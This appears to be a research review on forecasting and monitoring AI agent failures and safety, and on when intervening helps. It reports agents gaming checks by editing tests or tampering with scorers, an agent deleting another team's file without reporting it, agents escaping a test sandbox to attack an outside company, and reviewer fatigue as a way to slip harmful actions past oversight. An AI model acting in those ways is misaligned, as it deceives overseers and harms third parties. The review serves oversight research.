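Run-time signals predict the outcome better as the run goes on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed 63,657 SWE-agent runs of at least ten turns, so that short runs couldn't distort the comparison. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Training a predictor directly on same-task pairs, as Wang and colleagues do, gave only 0.547 after five turns.

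Wang and colleagues' own monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, a delay they found worked best. They set it to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. On Qwen3.6-27B, which solves about two thirds of the tasks, it saved 20.4% of the tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. The monitor must therefore have learned more than that failing runs are longer. It is unclear how much of this concerns the run rather than the task, because a monitor can also save tokens by stopping the agent on hopeless tasks.

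Failures are also easier to spot in weaker agents. After ten turns, the within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama-3 model and 0.569 for the largest. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task scores fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.66. The score was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The individual scores are rough, since the collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model. The trend may be because weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating themselves or misusing tools, while strong agents fail by doing competent work on a wrong idea.

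*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why early signs mislead. The researchers had five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answer difficult questions by searching the web, and tracked several measures of uncertainty, including the probabilities each model gave to its own words and its stated confidence. Halfway through a run, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and classifiers that combined the measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

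Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs included at least one switch to a new line of search, and the average was 8.5 switches per run. Doubts about a line of search that the agent is about to abandon do little to predict whether its final answer will be right. The correlation between stated confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

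### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the within-task evidence comes from coding agents that run on open models well behind the current frontier. The strongest agents will be harder to monitor if the trend with capability continues, which is uncertain. However, their runs are often far longer than 20 turns, which gives a monitor more time to spot a problem.

For customer service tasks, the evidence is incomplete. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that predicting from each agent's exact failure rate on each task would give a pooled AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 in the four domains of tau2-bench, the benchmark on which Cho and colleagues obtained 0.941. Estimating that rate from the agent's other attempts gave 0.75 to 0.90. Difficulty could therefore account for much of the 0.941, but the researchers tested Automata only on coding runs.

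They also did not test a strong language model as a monitor, and such a model may notice problems that counts and probes miss. Shen and colleagues found a small hint of this when they gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a human software engineer 30 failed and 10 successful runs, all from tasks with mixed results, without revealing the outcomes. Claude found a mistake in 19 of the failed runs and none of the successful ones, and the engineer found one in 23 of the failed runs and one of the successful ones. But GPT-6 Astra, which was shown runs presented differently, found mistakes in 46 of 47 failed runs and 8 of 10 successful ones. Because the readers saw complete runs, this is evidence about recognizing a failure afterwards, not about predicting it.

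Even a skilled monitor may raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose that 5% of runs fail, and a monitor catches 60% of them while flagging 10% of the successful runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it flags 30 failures and 95 successes, so only about a quarter of its alarms are correct. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) conclude in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that people should use such a monitor to choose which runs to review first, rather than to replace their review.

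## Can anyone forecast whether a task will be done safely?

Researchers who forecast agents' results usually predict whether a run will pass its tests, which doesn't settle whether it will be safe.

| | The run passes its tests | The run fails its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The agent fixes the bug and changes only the relevant code | The agent can't find the bug, reports this and changes nothing |
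| Unsafe | The agent edits the tests so that they pass, and leaves the bug in place | The agent leaves the bug in place and deletes a customer database while looking for it |

*EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives agents programming problems on which they can cheat, for example by editing the tests or by writing a program that only returns the tests' expected answers. Neither is a safe completion, because the agent hasn't done the task as intended. The log still records a success, so a forecaster trained on test results could learn to give its highest forecasts to the tasks that are easiest to cheat on.

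An agent that completes most of its tasks may complete far fewer of them safely. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Terra completed 97.5% of tasks on a household benchmark, but only 27.5% of its runs were both successful and confirmed safe. Judging from the paper's figures, the benchmark couldn't reach a verdict on about 7% of runs, so the true share was at most 34%. A forecaster who gave every run a 97.5% chance of success would have been perfectly calibrated on success but would have given no warning of the unsafe runs.

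More capable agents weren't reliably safer either. Gemini-3.7-Flash completed 96.2% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-27B completed 77.6%, but Gemini had slightly fewer confirmed safe successes (20.4% versus 23.0%).

### How much cheating depends on the model

The simplest forecast of whether a model will cheat is its past rate of cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. It is also the source of the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

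| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so knowing the model helps a forecaster a lot. Knowing only the developer helps much less, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, as the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

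These rates don't carry over directly to other tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one set of early test tasks. Cheating also depends on what the agent has seen. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments on six frontier models, in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. When the instructions mentioned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen anyone else's work, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with no submissions to look at, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An operator could therefore forecast cheating better by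 checking what the agent has recently read.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Serious harm is presumably much rarer than cheating, though nobody seems to have published a rate per run for ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, and its classifier rates 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified, and they can't provide a base rate without a count of the runs that went well.

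Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and that a forecaster catches 90% of the harmful runs while flagging 5% of the harmless ones. This would be an excellent forecaster by the standards of those that predict success. In 100,000 runs, it would produce these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

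Only 1.8% of the flagged runs are harmful, so a reviewer would open about 56 of them to find one. In general, if r is the share of runs that are harmful, c the share of those that the forecaster catches, and a the share of harmless runs that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

cr / (cr + a(1 − r)).

When harmful runs are very rare (r is tiny), the share of flags that are correct depends far more on the false-alarm rate, a, than on the share of harmful runs caught, c. Catching all 100 harmful runs instead of 90 would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 15%.

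Overall accuracy is useless here because a forecaster that calls every run safe is correct on 99.9% of runs, while this one is correct on 95%. The catch rate is also hard to measure, because 10,000 test runs would contain only about ten harmful ones. If the forecaster caught nine out of ten, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%.

Whether 5,085 checks are worth making depends on how bad a harmful run is compared with a check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to an unnecessary check, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that the system should have blocked. If each harmful run counts as 50, the checks add 5,085 in penalties and prevent at most 90 × 50 = 4,500, so it would be better not to check at all. Checking the flagged runs becomes worthwhile once a harmful run is worse than about 57 checks.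 Above about 9,500 checks, checking the unflagged runs is worthwhile too. The forecast is therefore useful only between those two figures. That range is wide, but a harmful run on a production database might well fall above it.

There is no standard way to set these weights. Turan chose the figure of 50 and treated the worst kind of miss as ten times as bad as the milder kind. Rabanser and colleagues multiplied the probability of a violation by its expected severity, and counted a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one.

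### Disagreement about what is risky

A forecaster also needs examples labeled harmful or harmless, and reviewers may not agree on the labels. Turan collected 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance reviewer, labeled each action as safe, needing approval or blocked. No people labeled the actions, so the study shows how much a reviewer's attitude can affect the labels, but not how much real engineers disagree.

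Turan measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two reviewers gave the same label to 76% of actions, and random labeling in the same proportions would have matched on 50%, kappa would be (0.76 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.52. Using a version of the formula for more than two reviewers, Turan also found a kappa of 0.52 across all three, which usually counts as moderate agreement. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), and the cautious and pragmatic reviewers agreed less well (0.42).

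The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. A forecaster that reproduced the cautious reviewer's labels perfectly would therefore flag at least 42 actions that the pragmatic reviewer considered safe, a false alarm rate of at least 48%. An operator who holds the pragmatic view would call this a terrible forecaster. (The study's reference labels came from one author, and the majority of the three reviewers matched them on 74% of actions.)

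Turan also had a language model score each action's risk from 0 to 100. The model had to flag nearly all the safe actions to catch every dangerous one, and a stronger model did only slightly better. Results would probably be better on ordinary work, which has fewer borderline cases.

Explicit rules reduce the disagreement. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules prohibit. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the language model that reads the runs may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants ways to cheat that software can detect, so it doesn't rely on human or model judges. This gives reliable labels, but only for the planted cheats.

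### Estimating the chance of reaching a forbidden state

Meta already predicts whether a code change will cause an incident, and Anthropic's Claude Code predicts whether an agent's next action is dangerous. Researchers have also tried to predict several steps ahead. For example, *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses past runs to estimate how often an agent in a given situation ends up in an unsafe state.

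Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert first defines breaking this rule as the unsafe state. The software then reduces every moment of a run to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of answers is a state.

Next, the software counts how often one state followed another in past runs. In the example, when the stove is off and the robot is in the kitchen, the chance that the stove is on at the next step is 31/184, or 17%. Like Cho and colleagues' predictor, the software adds one to each count to avoid probabilities of zero, but only for physically possible transitions.

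From these probabilities, the software can calculate the chance S(i) of staying safe forever after from state i. S is 0 for the unsafe state, and for any other state it is the average over what might come next,

S(i) = Σ P(j | i) × S(j),

where P(j | i) is the probability of moving from state i to state j.

Suppose a robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. It has a 90% chance of turning the stove off next, which ends the danger, and a 10% chance of leaving. Once outside, it has a 60% chance of coming back in time and a 40% chance of staying away too long. If S is the chance of staying safe from each location, then S(kitchen) = 0.9 + 0.1 × S(outside), and S(outside) = 0.6 × S(kitchen). Solving these gives 96% for the kitchen and 57% for outside. A monitor that raises an alarm when this chance falls below 90% would therefore do so as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, while the robot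 can still go back.

The operator can choose what an alarm does. In the household experiments, one version of the monitor added a warning to the agent's instructions. Compared with running unmonitored, the agent, which used the now old GPT-4o-mini, behaved unsafely 65% less often and completed 80% as many tasks. The strictest version, which halted the agent, cut unsafe behavior by 94% but reduced task completion further.

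Wang and Wei also tested the method in a driving simulator, where the driver wasn't a language model. They used seven scenarios that led to a crash or a broken traffic law, and the monitor raised an alarm before every violation. At a threshold of 30%, which produced no false alarms, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios. In three of the seven, it was under a second, too short for a person to do anything. At a threshold of 70%, only one scenario had such a short warning, and the longest was 38.66 seconds. However, a stricter threshold makes false alarms more likely.

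The monitor learned each scenario from only 30 runs, which is encouraging, although a formal guarantee of its accuracy would need far more. It can only warn of dangers that an expert has defined. The calculation also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current facts. This is plausible for a robot in a kitchen if the list of facts is good, but the list would be much harder to write for a coding agent that may touch thousands of files.

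### Simulating an action's consequences

A language model can instead predict what an action will do before the agent carries it out. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer and considers both immediate and later risks. *SeerGuard* (2026) does it for agents that operate a phone, after screening the user's instruction. Neither needs a list of states or a record of past runs, but *SafePred* reports that its forecasts are limited by the quality of the predicting model's reasoning and of the written safety policy.

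Zhao and colleagues tested such forecasts by giving seven models recorded runs of household tasks and office-style digital work, and asking whether the current action, or one up to five actions later, would be risky. Several models caught far fewer risky actions when looking beyond the current one. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because most actions were harmless and a model could miss many risky ones and still score well. Forecasting further ahead is harder partly because the model has to predict what the agent will do next as well as what each action will cause.

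They then let the forecasts decide which actions could go ahead, with mixed results. In the digital work, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100, but it used about six times as many tokens across the four agents. In the household tasks, the share of confirmed safe successes rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but fell slightly for two other agents and from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash. These falls may be noise, because GPT-5.6-Terra's share also fell, from 27.5% to 22.0%, in another version of the household test where it could consult the forecaster but never did.

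A higher safety score doesn't prove that the forecasts were accurate. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the forecasts given to Qwen's agent, its safety score rose further, to 90.1, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. The researchers also replaced the forecasts with evidence from running each action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary forecasts, because violations still occurred later in the runs.

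### What the task reveals without a model of the agent

An operator can also judge the potential for harm from the task and the agent's permissions, without predicting what the agent will do. Rabanser and colleagues list the ways in which agents cause harm beyond failing their tasks: they use external tools, change data and trigger irreversible side effects. This suggests asking whether a task could involve any of these three.

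| Property | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Deleting packages that the agent can reinstall | Discarding work that exists nowhere else |
| Does it affect anyone outside? | Editing a private draft | Buying something with the user's money |
| What can the agent reach? | A sample settings file | The file with the real passwords |

These properties mostly limit how bad the harm can be, rather than predict how likely it is. An agent that has no access to the production database can't delete it, however poor its judgment. The operator can use them for an agent with no track record, without estimating the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event. This reasoning is the only support for them, since none of these studies measured how well they predict harm.

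The description of a task can also make it look safer than it is. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A request to free up space sounds harmless, so the operator should look at everything the agent can delete rather than at what the task asks for. The agent's official permissions may not reliably show what it can do either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A forecast based on their official access would have put the risk to outsiders at zero.

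## When does intervening on a forecast improve the outcome?

A forecast improves the outcome only if someone acts on it and the action does more good than harm. The simplest case is a check that can catch a failure but can't make anything worse.

### The cost of a check

Suppose an uncaught failure costs L, a check costs c, and the check catches a share k of failures. If the probability of failure is p, the check saves pkL on average, so it is worthwhile when

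p > c / (kL).

If a failure costs $500, a check costs $20 and the reviewer catches 80% of failures, checking pays for itself once the probability of failure reaches 20/(0.8 × 500), or 5%. At that threshold, 24 out of 25 checks find nothing wrong. If the reviewer catches only 20% of failures, perhaps because the patches look tidy, the threshold rises to 20%.

The forecast is useful only if some runs fall above the threshold and others below it. Many of the coding agents described so far fail in a quarter or more of their runs, so with these costs an operator would check nearly every run, and the forecast would rarely change that decision. Suppose a better agent completes 1,000 runs, and a forecaster correctly gives half of them a 2% chance of failure and the other half a 20% chance.

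| Policy | Cost of checks | Losses avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Check everything | $20,000 | $44,000 | $24,000 |
| Check the riskier half | $10,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |

The forecast saves $6,000 here, the difference between the last two rows, but this depends on calibration. If the forecaster gave the riskier half only a 4% chance of failure, the operator would check nothing and lose the whole $30,000.

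### Interventions that spoil good runs

Interrupting an agent while it works can turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measure this by running the same tasks with and without an intervention. The recovery rate, r, is the share of would-be failures that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate, d, is the share of would-be successes that it spoils. If a share p of runs fail without the intervention, it changes the success rate by

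pr − (1 − p)d,

so it helps only if

p > d / (r + d).

An intervention that rescues 30% of failures and spoils 10% of successes therefore helps only when more than 25% of runs would fail.

The two rules combine into one. If spoiling a success also costs L, an intervention that costs c is worthwhile when p > (c/L + d)/(r + d). In the $500 example, with r = 0.8, a 5% chance of spoiling a good run (d = 0.05) raises the threshold from 5% to about 11%.

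Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model, which they call a critic, to predict failure after each step. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a short warning, up to three times per run. In a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, 89% of runs failed without intervention. The recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, so intervening should help if more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of runs would otherwise fail. At a failure rate of 89%, the formula predicts a 4.5-point gain in the success rate, and undoing actions raised it by 4.7 points.

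This margin is narrow because few runs succeeded without intervention. The reported rates are consistent with intervention spoiling nine of 16 runs that would otherwise have succeeded. With so small a sample, the disruption rate could be from 33% to 77%, which would put the threshold between about 74% and 87%. On the full set of 202 tasks, 94% of runs failed without intervention. At that failure rate, the pilot's rates predict a gain of about 8 points, but undoing actions gained only about 2 points and warnings gained 2.8. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) also cautions that recovery and disruption rates may not carry over from one setting to another.

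The table shows success rates without intervention and with the best of four versions of the intervention. HotPotQA questions require several facts, and GAIA tests general assistants.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

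Intervening lowered MiniMax's score on HotPotQA by about 26 points, even though the critic's overall AUROC was 0.94. Interventions often led to more interventions until the agent ran out of steps, and the share of runs with no answer rose from 3% to 46%. In one HotPotQA run, Qwen immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. The critic flagged a problem, the agent started searching, the critic flagged the search too, and the agent never gave its answer.

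All the HotPotQA losses came from interventions in the first two steps, so Vasudev and colleagues recommend waiting at least two steps before intervening. On ALFWorld, however, Qwen's gains disappeared when the critic could intervene only later in the run.

The AUROC of 0.94 may also overstate the critic's ability, because it is pooled across just 21 test tasks and may partly reflect task difficulty. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 57% of the time without intervention, 51% when the critic decided when to interrupt, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often but at random.

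Even perfect prediction would have helped only modestly. When the researchers counted only interventions on runs that would otherwise fail, the gains on HotPotQA were 4 to 8 points. These interventions can't disrupt a successful run, so the gain is the failure rate times the share of failures rescued (pr). Qwen gained 7.7 points, so the intervention rescued about 18% of its failures.

These limits apply to crude interventions. The critic had 0.6 billion parameters, but a 14-billion-parameter version trained on the same data predicted no better. The agent received only a warning that its action might lead to failure and that it should reconsider. The paper's appendix also includes a count of rescued and spoiled runs, which implies that GLM-4.7 benefited on HotPotQA and GAIA. That doesn't seem to match the paper's success rates, and the direct comparison of success rates is more trustworthy.

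### Forecasting whether help would help

Recovery and disruption rates are averages, but an operator has to decide whether to intervene in a particular run. Suppose an agent working alone has a 40% chance of fixing each of two bugs, and an engineer's help would raise the chance to 90% for the first and 45% for the second. The engineer should help with the first bug, but the operator can't tell the two apart from a forecast of the agent's success.

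In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point, then tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time, because the expert could rescue only some of these runs. Better calibration of the forecast didn't help in choosing between the two.

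Training the same kind of forecaster to predict the value of handing over, instead of the chance of failure, did help. In a test with an ideal expert, the average loss compared with the best choice in hindsight fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth roughly 1. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, the new forecaster handed over 35% of runs instead of 48%, and the success rate was 45% instead of 37%. The agents were small, old models, and the gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions.

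Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, similarly forecast success both with and without an intervention. They gave an agent outdated information about its surroundings, and the intervention made it look again. Their rule for when to intervene raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3% over 300 test runs, or nine extra successes, and never triggered the intervention when the agent's information was correct.

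Both methods need tasks that researchers can replay from the middle, which rules out most real work. An operator could instead choose at random which flagged runs to interrupt, then compare the results. The comparison would measure the net effect of intervening, but not separate recovery and disruption rates. Meta has used randomised trials to test risk forecasts in code review.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

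An intervention may be unnecessary because the agent is about to fix the problem itself. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that used computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of the errors without help. In one case, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field of an airline's website. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

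| | Computer tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent corrected | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps from error to correction | 2 | 3 |
| Longest correction, in steps | 78 | 48 |

On the computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46%. If that trend continues, interruptions will more often be unnecessary with newer agents. But agents completed the task in only 18% of the runs where they corrected some but not all of their errors, about the same as when they corrected none, compared with 60% of the runs where they corrected every error.

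Duan and colleagues also built ReCoF, which predicts whether an agent will correct an error. It uses the task and up to five recent steps, and combines a language model's assessment with classifiers trained on past errors. Its predictions were right for 74% to 77% of test errors, depending on the agent, compared with 56% to 67% for always predicting that the agent would correct the error. ReCoF correctly identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent didn't correct. The researchers never intervened based on its predictions, so we don't know whether using it would improve results.

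The short recovery times suggest a simpler rule of waiting two or three steps after a harmless error before stepping in. Waiting makes no sense after an error the agent can't undo, such as deleting a database. It can also make good advice less useful. *RIPPLE* (2026) tested written critiques on coding agents that had started to go wrong, and delaying the critique by five turns removed 16.9 of its 23.1 points of benefit. But in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), moving advice from the third step to the fourth raised one agent's success rate from 18% to 31%. The best moment evidently depends on the task and the agent, so a fixed delay is only a starting point.

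### Warnings and advice

A warning takes the fewest resources of any intervention, but its effect depends on its content. In *RIPPLE*'s tests, sending a full critique raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points compared with sending none. Sending only the suggested direction raised it by 15.6 points, and sending only the evidence of a problem raised it by 4.9. A generic critique added 2.2 points, while one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered the rate by 14.2. An alarm that contains only a probability of failure resembles the generic critique. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) also found that three kinds of warning did not consistently improve coding agents' success rates, though some may have saved tokens.

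Advice that helps a weak agent can hurt a strong one. Wang and colleagues tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 watched coding agents for mistakes and gave them corrective guidance. The guidance raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%. It may have interrupted sound plans more often when the agent was stronger. A stronger adviser might have helped Qwen3.6-27B, but an operator whose agent already runs on the best available model has no stronger adviser to use.

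Language models that can choose when to interrupt also tend to do so too readily. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), four models watched a small "student" model reason through mathematics, faulty code and brain teasers. They stepped in on 90% of problems, on average after seeing 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the solutions that would have been correct. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference. Human participants, who saw only brain teasers, intervened less often and later.

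The interruptions still helped overall, because 25.5% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one and only 5.4% did the reverse. But the student was right only 43% of the time on its own, and its helpers often gave it the solution. Helpers that step in this readily would probably do more harm to a strong agent. An operator can limit that harm by using the watching model's estimate as a forecast and setting the threshold for interrupting separately.

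### Restarts and repeated attempts

Restarting a confused agent from nothing, called a cold restart, removes its history but also discards any progress. Wang and colleagues compared this with a restart that saves the interrupted agent's code edits. The new agent starts with a fresh conversation and can inspect, apply or discard the old edits. The researchers did not give it a written summary because summaries led the new agent to repeat the old one's mistakes.

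For Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor was set to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. It stopped 39% of all runs, and 59% of the stopped runs would have failed.

| | Cold restart | Restart with saved edits |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued (r) | 20.2% | 28.9% |
| Successful runs spoiled (d) | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Failure rate needed to break even, d/(r + d) | 58% | 23% |
| Overall success rate (66.6% without restarts) | 66.8% | 71.8% |
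| Extra tokens used | 18.2% | 43.8% |

With the same alarms, cold restarts gained about as many successes as they lost, while saving the edits raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points. Improving the response to an alarm therefore mattered more than any plausible improvement in the forecast. The gain is about 26 extra successes in 500 runs on 100 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. For the two other agents, it was only 3 to 4 points.

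Cold restarts also test whether the monitor can detect bad attempts or only hard tasks. If an agent has a 60% chance of fixing a bug, a new attempt also has a 60% chance, so restarting helps only if the monitor stops attempts whose chance has fallen below that. Of the runs that Wang and colleagues' monitor stopped, 41% would have succeeded if left alone, and 42% succeeded after a cold restart. At this setting, the monitor was apparently detecting hard tasks rather than bad attempts. Cold restarts gained up to 2.6 points with the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, which fits the earlier evidence that failing runs are easier to recognize in weaker agents.

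Another option is to let two attempts finish and keep the better one. This never disrupts an agent, so the only new risk is choosing the worse attempt. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiments on HotPotQA, always choosing the better attempt would have gained 7 to 11 points, compared with 4 to 8 for perfectly targeted interruptions.

But perfect selection is as unrealistic as perfect prediction. When Vasudev and colleagues used their critic to choose between a successful and a failed attempt, it picked the successful one on 7 of 11 tasks for one agent and 2 of 8 for another. Tests make the choice easier for code. Running every task twice also roughly doubles the cost, and it is impossible when an attempt has effects outside the computer, such as the purchase of a plane ticket.

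### Moving effort between tasks

An operator without enough computing budget to attempt every task can also use forecasts to choose which ones to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this with recorded coding runs. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible within the budget. Whenever a policy chose a task, the software picked one of the recorded attempts at that task at random, subtracted its tokens from the budget and revealed whether it had succeeded.

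With a limit of 2 million tokens, attempting the tasks in turn solved 53 of them. A policy that started from another model's record and favored tasks with a high chance of success per token solved 162. Knowing the true success rates would have raised this only to 173. The policy updated its estimates after each attempt, but this wasn't essential, since a fixed ranking based on the other model's results solved 167.

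Aborting runs was much less useful. On 250 tasks with another agent, a policy that took tasks in order and stopped unpromising runs after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation by task, depending on the budget. It did no better than the same policy without the stopping. Adding the monitor to the allocation policy didn't help either, with an estimated 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks solved.

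The researchers then simulated better monitors. With a budget of 10 million tokens, adding a monitor became worthwhile only when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84, and with 5 million, about 0.93. The real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. On another collection of tasks, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. When tokens are scarce, a policy that already picks easy tasks that need few tokens wastes little on failing runs, so a monitor can't save much.

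The size of the advantage depends on the goal. Solving the most tasks requires skipping the hard ones, but a company may need a particular hard bug fixed more than ten easy ones. The experiment also gave the allocation policies each task's average token use, which nobody knows exactly for a new task. It was a replay, and its monitor looked only at the first five turns. Wang and colleagues' monitor, which waits 20 steps, did save tokens, but they didn't compare it with allocation by task.

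### When people have time to check

Human checks can save time if they come early enough. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. The researchers estimated how often each step goes wrong and how long it takes to confirm a result, find an error and have the agent redo its work. An algorithm then placed the checks where they would minimize the expected total time.

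If each step is 91% reliable, as the researchers assumed for image editing, an agent has a 39% chance of completing ten steps without an error. Checking after every step would be tedious, but with a single check at the end, the user has to search through all ten steps when something is wrong. The algorithm's checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them to one check at the end. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and added 4.5% when it came late. Six of the seven trials contained an error, so the savings would be smaller with a more reliable agent.

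The study had one person supervising one agent. With many agents, reviewers don't have time for everything, and a check that passes the cost rule may displace a more valuable one. A reviewer who catches 80% of failures saves an average of $400 by checking a run with a 10% chance of a $5,000 failure, but only $96 by checking one with a 60% chance of a $200 failure. A queue sorted by probability of failure alone would put the $200 risk first. When reviewers are short of time, it is better to sort by expected savings, pkL, per minute of review.

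Queues also grow quickly as reviewers approach their limit. Suppose a reviewer can do ten checks an hour. If requests arrive at random and checks vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average time of 1/(10 − a) hours from request to decision, where a is the number of requests per hour. The average is 30 minutes at eight requests an hour and two hours at 9.5. Lowering the threshold slightly can therefore delay every decision, including urgent ones.

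Tired reviewers may also stop reading carefully. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first C checks, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further check, to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier, most of which were borderline. The table shows how many dangerous actions went ahead, either because the system didn't send them to the reviewer or because the reviewer was too tired to notice.

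| Checks before fatigue (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Same, if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to the reviewer let more danger through than sending about two thirds of them. Someone could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. With C = 25 and 50 routine actions before the malicious one, a system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time, while a system that sent 26% left the reviewer fresh enough to catch it.

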